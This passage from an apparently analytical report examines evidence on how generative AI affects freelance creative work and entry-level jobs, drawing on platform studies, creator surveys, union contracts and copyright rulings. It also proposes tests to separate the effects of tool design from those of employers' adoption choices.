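The figures add some evidence of foresight to developers' own statements. Since the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, a company selling AI for entry-level office work could hardly say it had never thought of the risk to young workers. The figures don't show what anyone expected when they built the earlier tools.

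Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation for the early fall in hiring is that employers were acting on expectations about AI. If they are right, developers' forecasts and demonstrations may have helped reduce hiring before AI could do the work. To test this, researchers would need to know what hiring managers read and believed when they cancelled vacancies, which payroll records don't include.

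## Measure the effects on writing and creative work

Payroll records, like the layoff counts, miss freelancers, who include many writers, illustrators and translators. Freelancers are paid by the drawing, by the word or through royalties, so they lose income through fewer commissions, lower fees or fewer sales. If the advertising agency used to send its overflow to a freelance copywriter and now gives it to a chatbot, she hears from the agency less often. She may fill the gap with worse-paid jobs or spend more unpaid hours looking for clients, but she will still give her occupation as copywriter in a government survey.

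A freelance writer who loses work may live abroad. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) studies a freelancing platform that is based in the United States but draws many of its workers from India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe. When an American client stops hiring a writer in Lahore, the loss doesn't appear in American employment figures.

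Freelance markets are useful to researchers because they react quickly, since a client who buys a single task can stop buying it the next day. An employee's job usually combines many tasks under a rigid contract, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, so the early use of AI may not show up in ordinary employment statistics. This difference also makes freelance results a poor guide to the size of any effect on salaried jobs.

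AI can reduce freelancers' income in three ways. Clients may use a tool instead of commissioning anyone, other sellers may fill the market with AI-made works that compete for the same buyers, or clients may keep commissioning people but pay them less. There is good evidence of lost commissions, fairly good evidence of competition from AI-made works, and less evidence of falling fees.

### Clients who do it themselves

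*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) contains one of the first estimates. It uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare people who offered writing, editing or proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. Designers and artists lost almost exactly as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. The releases came at different times and affected different people, so a seasonal slump in writing can't explain both results.

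The 2% figure probably understates the fall in jobs. It comes from a formula that can include months without any jobs, but the result is hard to interpret as a percentage when most months have none. Hui and colleagues also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that writers who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Combining these declines (0.90 × 0.953) suggests that jobs fell by roughly 14%.

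Among employees, the losses seem to have fallen on beginners. But on Upwork, neither a long record nor a high success rate protected freelancers, and there were some signs that the best freelancers lost more. Hui and colleagues suggest either that top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared, or that AI helped weaker freelancers more. Their data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out work that freelancers found elsewhere and anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

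In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted the jobs that clients posted. They found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The data covered 1.4 million posts up to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

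Grouping writing with coding may hide a difference in how AI affects them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more tasks and earned more. *AI and Jobs* (2023), an early platform study, also found that completed jobs fell in some freelance markets and rose in others.

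Teutloff and colleagues looked at skills in finer detail, sorting more than three million posts into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. They then used GPT-4o, with human checks, to label each group. In 12 groups, including blog writing and several kinds of translation, a non-expert could do the job with a chatbot. In 59, AI would help but the job still needed an expert. The other 45 served as the comparison. They included most graphic design because the first version of ChatGPT could not make pictures.

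Posts for the replaceable skills fell by 24% relative to the comparison groups. Part of that gap comes from a 17% rise in posts in the comparison groups. In absolute terms, posts for replaceable skills fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues give 7% because they subtract 17 from 24.

The decline was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. Posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59%, property descriptions and similar real-estate writing by 52%, and blog writing by 20%. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant decline. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while Arabic and Hebrew held up better. This difference is consistent with AI being the cause, because language models handle Western languages better. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, but blog writers who can't program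 can't do that work.

### Three years later

All of these estimates stop in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and clients might still have been experimenting. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork, found that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as job posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The paper suggests that people may now use ChatGPT to draft blog posts and product descriptions they would otherwise have commissioned.

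They also sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 points |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 points |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | −0.14 points |
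| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 points |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 points |

Content writing's share of posts fell by almost a third that year, from 1.84% to 1.27%. Clients were evidently still moving away from freelance writers more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

Categories that were relatively more common in ChatGPT tended to lose ground on Upwork, a pattern that held in 43 of 63 categories. If anything, the method makes this pattern harder to detect, because a category with unusually few Upwork posts in early 2023 would look both relatively more common in ChatGPT and faster-growing on Upwork.

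Chin and colleagues call their evidence descriptive and say it doesn't show a simple pattern of substitution. Both companies have reasons to prefer that interpretation, since OpenAI sells the tool and Upwork needs clients who hire people. But they also report a collapse in content writing, which is awkward for both, so the finding is more believable than if a competitor had reported it.

### AI works that crowd the market

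Creators can also lose income when no client has replaced anyone. Stock-image sites sell licences for ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, one of the largest sites began accepting AI images if artists labelled them, but excluded them from some categories, partly because of legal concerns about pictures containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the categories that accepted AI images with those that did not. The site charges the same price for every image and pays the artist 33%, so artists could not respond by cutting their prices.

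Goldberg has since revised the estimates. The figures below come from the summary of his May 2026 talk in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series*.

| Measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 pictures the site would have sold without the change, it sold 182 with it, about 72 of them conventional pictures and 110 AI images. Customers got more choice, and the site earned more. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, since the 2025 draft put the rise in total sales at only 39%, but conventional artists do worse in both versions.

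Sales of conventional images fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them. The artists who stayed may therefore have sold about as many images each as before, while the loss fell on those who left. This is a rough inference, because an artist who stops uploading can still sell old images. But if the inference is right, a survey of artists who are still working would miss most of the loss.

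The site's managers chose to admit AI images, and customers chose to license them. The site's owner also develops AI tools, so it is both a developer and an adopter. It could expand its sales without wanting any photographer to leave.

Book buyers usually have less information than the site's customers, because authors rarely disclose that they used AI. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched the books to daily Amazon sales figures from one of the five biggest publishers. The detector flagged more than 25% of the text in a fifth of the books. Those books earned only 11.3% of revenue around their release, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about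 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

Over the same period, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. That drop exaggerates the crowding because the sample contains no books from before 2023, and books tend to sell best when they are new. The average would have fallen as the sample aged even without AI.

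Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by counting only each book's sales up to 90 days after its release. By this measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI spread latest and least, and where revenue per book rose by 35%. Crowding would produce this pattern, but genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe their results as associational. A boom in human self-publishing could also have divided readers' spending among more books.

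The people crowding the market are often authors too, so some writers are displacing others. Of 385 author names that released further AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. Eight titles under one name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon took its share.

Illustrators may also respond by publishing less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. They found that illustrators who did not rely on AI uploaded fewer posts and that illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Illustrators of characters that attracted more AI images, such as those from Pokémon, reduced their uploads the most. Comic artists cut back less, because comics need a consistent style from one picture to the next and so were harder to imitate. Uploads and bookmarks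 don't measure income, though illustrators who earn money from an audience need its attention.

### Lower fees

The platform data show little evidence that clients now pay less per job. Among Upwork writers who found work in a given month, income fell by 5.1% and the number of jobs by 4.7%, so pay per job barely changed, although the income estimate is imprecise. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding posts offered higher pay and involved more complex work.

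Average pay per job can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose clients post five simple jobs at $100 and five difficult ones at $300, for an average of $200. If they use a chatbot for three of the simple jobs, the average for the remaining seven rises to $243, while total spending on posted jobs falls from $2,000 to $1,700.

Chin and colleagues found something similar in job posts that involve AI. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers on these jobs seem to do more work for more money, at almost the same hourly rate.

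The record for translators is longer, because machine translation was common well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its Translate app, and found that greater use of the app was associated with lower employment of translators. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports their estimate as about 28,000 fewer positions. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked and began to fall at about the same time. Both findings are consistent with translators facing cheaper competition, though timing alone is weak evidence of a cause.

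A change in the job can lower pay even if no client cuts a rate. Suppose a translation agency pays 10 cents a word for translating and 5 cents a word for correcting a machine's draft. A translator who translates 500 words an hour earns $50 an hour. To earn as much by correcting drafts, she has to correct 1,000 words an hour, and the agency has to find her twice as many words to fill the same hours.

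### What creators report

Creators report worse effects than most of these measurements show. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business.

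The respondents were unlikely to be typical. Jiang, a researcher and professional illustrator, recruited 343 by asking artists in the same social network to share a form online. The other 35 came from an artists' convention or trusted contacts. The invitation said the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI. But the researchers checked the online recruits' portfolios or other evidence to confirm that they were professionals.

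The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, and about 800 of roughly 12,500 replied. Of those, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. If translators replied at the same rate as other members, and none of those who didn't reply had lost work, only about 2% of the union's translators would have been affected. The true figure is probably much higher, but the survey can't show how much. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that 39% of 258 published novelists believed AI had already hurt their income.

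Respondents may also be wrong about why they lost work. An illustrator whose client stops sending work rarely learns whether the client bought an AI tool, found someone cheaper or ran out of money.

Dislike of AI doesn't explain all the complaints, though. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 21 of whom used generative AI in their work. Thirteen of the 21 users said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, compared with three of the nine non-users. One designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. The sample is tiny, but these users had chosen to use the tools, and several praised them for improving their own productivity.

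Official statistics show much less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, a 2026 study by the economist Christos Makridis, compares American artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models. It finds little sign that exposure reduced earnings through 2023, but the results for employment are more mixed.

The surveys and the official data contradict each other less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues asked artists about their experience two years later, after image generators had improved. One of Makridis's sources, a government survey of employers, leaves out the self-employed. His index measures exposure to language models, so an illustrator who loses work to an image generator may score as barely exposed. People who give up art altogether also drop out of the average. The surveys are convincing evidence that some creators have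 lost work, but neither they nor the official data can establish what share have.

Some artists have benefited from the spread of AI art. One illustrator and printer told Jiang and colleagues that it had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important. That proof takes work to produce, and one artist in the survey now records the making of most pieces in case someone accuses them of using AI.

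### What studios agreed to

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement followed a 148-day strike by Hollywood screenwriters and ran until May 2026. It barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or as source material. Without that rule, a studio could have generated a rough script, hired a writer to fix it, and paid her the lower fee for an adaptation. Studios had to tell writers if any material they provided came from AI, and they could not require writers to use AI. Writers could use it if the studio consented.

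These terms protected hired writers' pay and credit, but they did not require studios to order as many scripts as before. Another part of the agreement came closer to protecting jobs by setting a minimum number of writers for many television series.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also reached an agreement with the studios in 2023, which ran until mid-2026. A studio needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica of them. If it made the replica while the actor was working on a film and then used it for extra scenes in that film, it generally had to pay for the days the actor would have worked, which removed much of the saving from replacing them. Protection was much weaker against AI-generated characters that did not resemble any particular actor. To use one, a studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement with video-game companies also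 requires consent for replicas, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike.

All of these duties apply to companies that adopt AI. Amazon and Apple bargain alongside the studios, but the agreements bind them as producers of films and television, regardless of any AI they develop elsewhere.

Most creative workers have no such contract. Only 12% of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed belonged to a union. American antitrust law generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, so illustrators who agree on minimum fees may be accused of price-fixing.

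### What copyright protects

Copyright law applies to developers because they copy books and pictures to train their models. In the United States, they may do this without permission if it counts as fair use. To decide whether it does, a court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect of the copying on the market for that work.

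"Purpose" here means the purpose of the copying, such as writing a parody or training a model. It has little to do with what the developer wants to happen to workers. A developer that hopes to put every novelist out of business could still have a purpose that a court considers "transformative", meaning that it uses the books for something new. Courts consider the market effect separately, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it, so a developer that wishes novelists well might still lose because its product took sales from their books.

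Two federal judges in San Francisco addressed this question within days of each other in June 2025. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, but they disagreed about the market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The authors had complained that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining about schools that teach children to write well, and said it was not the kind of “competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act”. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims, and authors did not have to show that they had lost sales.

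In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a language model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a language model can produce an enormous number of competing books. He thought this "market dilution" could defeat a fair-use defence in many cases. Meta still won, because the writers suing it had not produced evidence of such dilution.

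Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study of Amazon as evidence on the questions Chhabria asked. It shows AI-heavy books competing with human-written ones on a large scale, which nobody had documented for the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. But an author suing Meta would have to connect the harm to Meta's copying, and the study doesn't identify which model produced each book. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that competition without copying is not infringement. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books produced just as much competition on Amazon, the novelists it displaced would have no copyright claim against its developer.

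Other rulings have concerned the effects on particular works. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had copied the publisher Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal cases to build a research tool that competed with the publisher's own. Ross's tool used AI, but not generative AI. In October 2025, a judge in New York allowed authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were too similar to the originals.

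A copywriter who loses her job because a chatbot can write slogans has no copyright claim unless someone copied her slogans. Even then she probably has none, because American law normally makes an employer the owner of what its employees write at work. Any claim, and any money from it, would belong to the agency that dismissed her. Screenwriters are usually in the same position because studios own most of the scripts they commission, but a union contract can protect screenwriters' work even when the studio owns the copyright.

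## Test whether design or adoption explains the effect

A legislator choosing whom to regulate needs to know whether the design of AI or its adoption caused job losses, although a union can bargain over AI without proving what caused them. Neither the job losses nor developers' intentions are enough on their own to establish the cause.

Job losses are poor evidence of what a developer intended. Suppose an agency that bought a writing tool now employs eight copywriters instead of ten. The tool's developer may have wanted that cut, needed it, expected it or never thought about it, and the result would be the same. The agency might also have cut the jobs because orders fell. A developer's intent is also a poor predictor of job losses. Mechanize's founders set out to automate the whole economy, but companies often fail to achieve their goals.

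Reassuring statements are no more reliable. In July 2025 Marc Benioff, CEO of the software company Salesforce, argued that AI agents would not cause mass unemployment because they were not reliable enough to automate whole jobs (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). About a month later, Burleigh (2025) reported in Fortune that Salesforce had cut about 4,000 customer-service roles because, in Benioff's words, he needed "less heads". The two statements are compatible, since 4,000 jobs are not mass unemployment, but nobody could have predicted the cuts from his earlier statement.

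Separating the effects of design from those of adoption requires comparing cases where one changes and the other stays the same. Five such tests are possible in principle, though there is little evidence for some of them.

### One tool, different employers

Employers that adopt the same tool should cut jobs by similar amounts if the tool's design determines its effect, but the results should vary widely if employers' choices matter more.

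Customer support is the best-known comparison. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company and its subcontractors. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats, which the workers could edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. Fewer workers quit, but the most skilled gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

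Other companies have used similar models to answer customers directly, as Klarna did. Salesforce put its own AI agent, Agentforce, on its help site in early 2025. Salesforce says that within months Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them. The company also says it moved hundreds of support engineers into other jobs and left some vacancies unfilled. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, and the company is describing the same cuts as Benioff, then Salesforce eliminated more than 3,000 roles without moving the people who held them into other jobs at the company.

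This comparison doesn't establish that the assistant preserved jobs and the agent destroyed them, because the employers differed as well as the tools. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, so its account of the results serves as advertising. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could not observe the software company's total demand for labour either. If each worker solves 15% more problems, the company can handle the same number with 13% fewer people (1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13). Cheaper support doesn't cause more problems such as forgotten passwords, so demand may not grow enough to absorb the difference. The researchers note that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for AI that replaces them altogether.

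Studies of many firms come closer to holding the tool constant, because most firms buy the same few products. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption at most firms was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions. Yet the executives' plans differed by company size, with larger companies more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs and smaller ones to add technical jobs.

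Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked 21,559 American firms' payments to AI companies with employment records drawn from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, headcount rose by 10.2% and entry-level headcount by 12% over the following two years, relative to similar firms that adopted later. Lighter spenders showed no clear change. Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found fewer juniors at firms that had advertised for AI specialists, and the Danish study found no difference. If broadly similar products accompany growth at some employers and a decline in junior staff at others, their design can't fully explain the effect.

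### Why comparisons between adopters mislead

That conclusion depends on the comparisons being sound. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink on four problems with such comparisons: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption badly, employers act before they adopt, and effects spread from one firm to another.

The first problem matters a lot in the study by Kharazian and colleagues, where adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than other firms. Comparing them with later adopters helps, but new funding may lead a start-up to begin both spending heavily on AI and recruiting staff in the same month. All three researchers work for Ramp, which supplied the payment data, or Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment records. They acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms.

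In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots. Where employers encouraged use and also provided a chatbot and training, the figure was 93%. Since the two groups differ by only about 50 percentage points, comparing them would miss about half of any effect that depended simply on having used a chatbot.

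Employers that haven't adopted AI may still cut jobs because they expect to buy it soon or are losing clients to adopters. Those cuts make adopters look better by comparison, as does the tendency of growing firms to adopt first. The 10% growth among heavy spenders is good evidence that a firm can buy a lot of AI without shrinking, but much weaker evidence that AI creates jobs overall.

### One employer, different tools

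Suppose a company gives one support team an AI assistant and another an autonomous agent, and gives both managers the same budget and instructions. If design matters, the team with the agent should shrink more. No published trial appears to have made this comparison and tracked staffing for long enough to find out.

The closest evidence on employment comes from American payroll data, which show that employment weakened for young workers in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But this finding compares occupations rather than product designs, and it reflects both how one company designed its models and how people used them. Anthropic also found that people delegate more in Claude Code than in its chat products, even on the same model. That supports the idea that design affects delegation, but it doesn't show that delegation affects jobs.

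Design may also affect what workers learn, since they can copy an assistant's suggestions but would have nothing to copy if an agent answered the customers itself. In the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond looked at how workers performed when the assistant broke down. Those who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first had it. The improvement grew with months of use, and it appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

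An assistant can also make experts' skills less scarce, as the imagined tool for aircraft maintenance would. The researchers found signs that the assistant they studied taught novices to write more like the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but could also disrupt the routines of top performers.

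A large support centre could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign teams to the two tools and count everyone's paid hours after two years, including contractors'.

### One tool, different labour rules

If employers' freedom to cut jobs explains the losses, the same tool should lead to fewer job losses in countries where dismissing people is difficult. Comparing Denmark with the United States wouldn't test this, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

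*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) compared large firms in the US and the EU from January 2021 to October 2025. It examined changes within each firm, so that a slump affecting a firm's whole staff would not count as an effect of AI. Early-career employment fell by similar amounts in both regions after 2022, especially in jobs more exposed to AI. The losses were more closely tied to entry-level positions in the EU, while in the US they were concentrated in large occupations with high exposure.

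Stronger protection in much of Europe therefore doesn't seem to have prevented the decline. One reason may be that laws against dismissal protect only people who already have a job. If AI mainly reduces hiring, these laws don't help graduates who never receive an offer, and they may make employers more reluctant to hire them.

The similarity doesn't prove that design is responsible either. European and American employers both faced rising interest rates in 2022, which could also explain the similarity. The study measures occupations' exposure to AI, so it can't show that firms were using the same tools. Labour laws also vary widely within the European Union. Bagnoli and colleagues cite research that found almost no effect in Finland in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and other research that found cuts to junior jobs in Britain, where dismissal is easier. That fits the idea that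 labour rules matter, but two countries studied with different methods are too few to rely on.

Small average effects make the test even harder. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, who reported so little change in employment that there was hardly any effect for labour law to reduce.

### Before and after more autonomous features

Coding agents that could finish whole tasks spread during 2025. If greater autonomy costs jobs, losses should have accelerated after that, particularly among programmers.

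Among young American workers as a whole, the shortfall in exposed jobs did not grow faster after AI agents were released in 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% in June 2026. That is growth of about 0.47 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.36 in the second. The comparison is crude because it covers many occupations that had no good agent in 2025. Employers may also take years to reorganise. Among the heavy spenders in the Ramp data, employment changed gradually, so the effect of agents released in 2025 might not be visible until 2027.

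The decline also began too early to fit easily with explanations based on product releases. Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs kept falling for more than three years after it lost its pandemic gains, even after interest rates levelled off and began to fall.

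That makes a lasting cause more likely than a temporary one, but it doesn't link the losses to AI or to any particular feature.

### Would another developer have supplied the tool?

If rivals would have sold employers much the same product, removing one AI developer should make little difference to employment. The evidence that they would have is only circumstantial. Klarna automated customer service with OpenAI's technology and Salesforce did so with its own product, which suggests that neither supplier was essential to that kind of automation. Several companies also sell coding agents.

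A proper test would need a popular tool to disappear from one place for a long time while remaining available elsewhere. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is too short to show up in hiring.

A developer can affect workers even if a rival would eventually have built the same tool. Suppose an agency dismisses two copywriters six months earlier because one developer finished its tool first. Together, the copywriters lose a year of paid work. Every developer may be right that the others would have gone ahead without it, but the dismissals still would not have happened without the industry as a whole. A rule that binds one company may therefore achieve nothing, even if the same rule would work when applied to all of them.

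### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical study could control both the tool and the employer's instructions. Some firms would receive an assistant and others an autonomous agent, and half of each group would also have a target for cutting labour costs. The invented results below are changes in headcount after two years.

| | No cost target | Cost target |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −1% | −8% |
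| Agent | −4% | −14% |

The fall in headcount is 13 percentage points larger when a firm has an agent and a target than when it has an assistant and no target. Switching to the agent alone accounts for 3 of those points, and adding the target alone accounts for 7. The remaining 3 appear only when a firm has both, perhaps because an agent lets managers meet a target they would otherwise have missed.

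Those last 3 points come from the two causes acting together. One way to divide them is to average each cause's effect with and without the other. Design adds 3 points without a target and 6 with one, for an average of 4.5. The target adds 7 points with an assistant and 10 with an agent, for an average of 8.5. By this method, design explains about a third of the difference, but the method is a convention, and others would give different shares.

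Real firms choose their own tools, so comparing them can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of design. If all the firms with targets buy the agent and all the firms without targets buy the assistant, a researcher will see only the −14% and the −1%. She might attribute the whole 13-point gap to design, although design never adds more than 6 points in this example.

Even a perfect estimate of design's share would not reveal the developer's intent. The agent's effect is 3 points larger than the assistant's whether its developer hoped to replace office workers or to spare programmers some tedious work. A developer that badly wanted to replace people but built a useless agent would have a design share of zero. If the agent's sales team suggested the target and helped managers calculate it, the developer shares responsibility with employers for the target's 7 points, and the sales pitch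 would be better evidence of intent than any figure in the table.

### A coding agent at a software firm

Two hypothetical cases show how the tests work alongside the five claims about intent. In the first, a software firm with 120 programmers buys a coding agent after its finance director orders a 10% cut in the engineering payroll. Over the next year, the firm dismisses six programmers and leaves twelve vacancies unfilled, which brings the total to 102. Its sales hold steady.

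A similar firm used the same agent without a target and went from 120 programmers to 117, a drop of 2.5%. Another had the same target but only a code-completion assistant, and it cut 9%. The firm with both the agent and the target cut 15%, which is 12.5 percentage points more than the firm without the target and 6 points more than the firm without the agent. If the three firms really were alike, both the agent and the target mattered, and the employer's decision to set a target apparently mattered more.

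The agent's developer charges by the token and has the agent ask a programmer for review. Customers that kept all their programmers spent as much as those that cut staff, and renewed as often. This is evidence against the claim that the developer makes its money by displacing workers. But the developer had published a forecast that junior programming jobs would shrink, so it foresaw the job losses. It had also sold only an assistant until customers began leaving for a rival's agent, which supports the claim that the market selects products that replace labour.

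The firm used the agent to displace programmers. The developer expected some customers to do this but did not need them to. An email in which the developer's sales staff proposed the 10% target would change the conclusion about the developer, since it would suggest that the developer was selling payroll cuts.

### An image tool at a publisher

The second hypothetical case is a publisher that commissions 300 book covers a year from freelance illustrators at $800 each. The next year it publishes the same number of books, but makes 180 of the covers with an image tool that costs $40 per finished cover and commissions the other 120. Illustrators receive $144,000 less, the developer receives $7,200 and the publisher saves the rest. Another publisher buys the same tool, uses it only for advertisements it had never paid anyone to illustrate, and commissions as many covers as before. The tool therefore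 did not force the first publisher to cut commissions.

This developer's records, however, show that it relied on displacing illustrators to make money. Its website sets the $40 price beside an illustrator's $800 fee, and its revenue forecast assumes that publishers will move 60% of their commissions to the tool. It once offered a cheaper plan that produced only rough sketches for illustrators to work from, but dropped the plan because it earned too little. If publishers had kept commissioning every cover from illustrators, the business would have failed by its own forecast. The displacement itself happened because the publisher chose to use the tool.

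| Claim | Coding agent | Image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement is the aim | No: the developer gave up no profit to see programmers go | No: it would gladly sell covers to authors who never hired an illustrator |
| Displacement is the means | Not on this evidence: customers that keep their staff are worth as much | Yes: its forecast depends on lost commissions |
| Displacement is a foreseen side effect | Yes: it published a forecast of fewer junior jobs | No: it relied on the losses as well as foreseeing them |
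| Displacement is neither intended nor foreseen | No | No |
| The market selects labour-replacing products | Probably: it lost customers until it sold an agent | Perhaps: its sketching plan failed, but a rival's might have succeeded |

Companies appear to be moving money from freelancers to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) followed thousands of firms' spending from 2021 to 2025 and found that they were replacing online freelance labour with AI at different rates. Kharazian and colleagues report that a one-dollar fall in freelance spending went with about three cents of extra spending on AI. Some firms may have cut freelance budgets for other reasons, so this isn't the price of replacing a freelancer. But if developers collect only a few cents for each dollar that workers lose, they can earn far less from automating work than the total wage bill.

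### Remedies and objections

If the market rewards tools that replace labour, the obvious response is to change those incentives. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson favour tax reform, so that employers gain less by choosing machines over people, and public support for research into tools that make workers more valuable. Both measures would apply to the coding agent, whose developer made it more autonomous in response to its customers.

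AI is often so much cheaper than people that the tax remedy would hardly affect employers' choices. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $306 on a $4,000 monthly salary. Abolishing the tax would reduce the saving from replacing that worker with a $1,000-a-month "AI employee" from $3,306 to $3,000. That could matter for tools that cost nearly as much as the people they replace, but the government would lose revenue on every worker, including the many whom employers had no plans to replace. It wouldn't help the illustrators, because publishers don't pay payroll tax on freelancers' fees.

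Gans's objection that nobody can reliably predict a tool's effect on workers from its design applies to research funding. The customer-support assistant gives his view some support, because it helped novices but also made it possible to do the same work with fewer people. Public money might also pay for research that companies would have done anyway. A funder could partly answer both objections by paying for the missing trials of different tools at one employer. Companies have little reason to publish such trials, and the results would show whether design makes enough difference to be worth subsidising.

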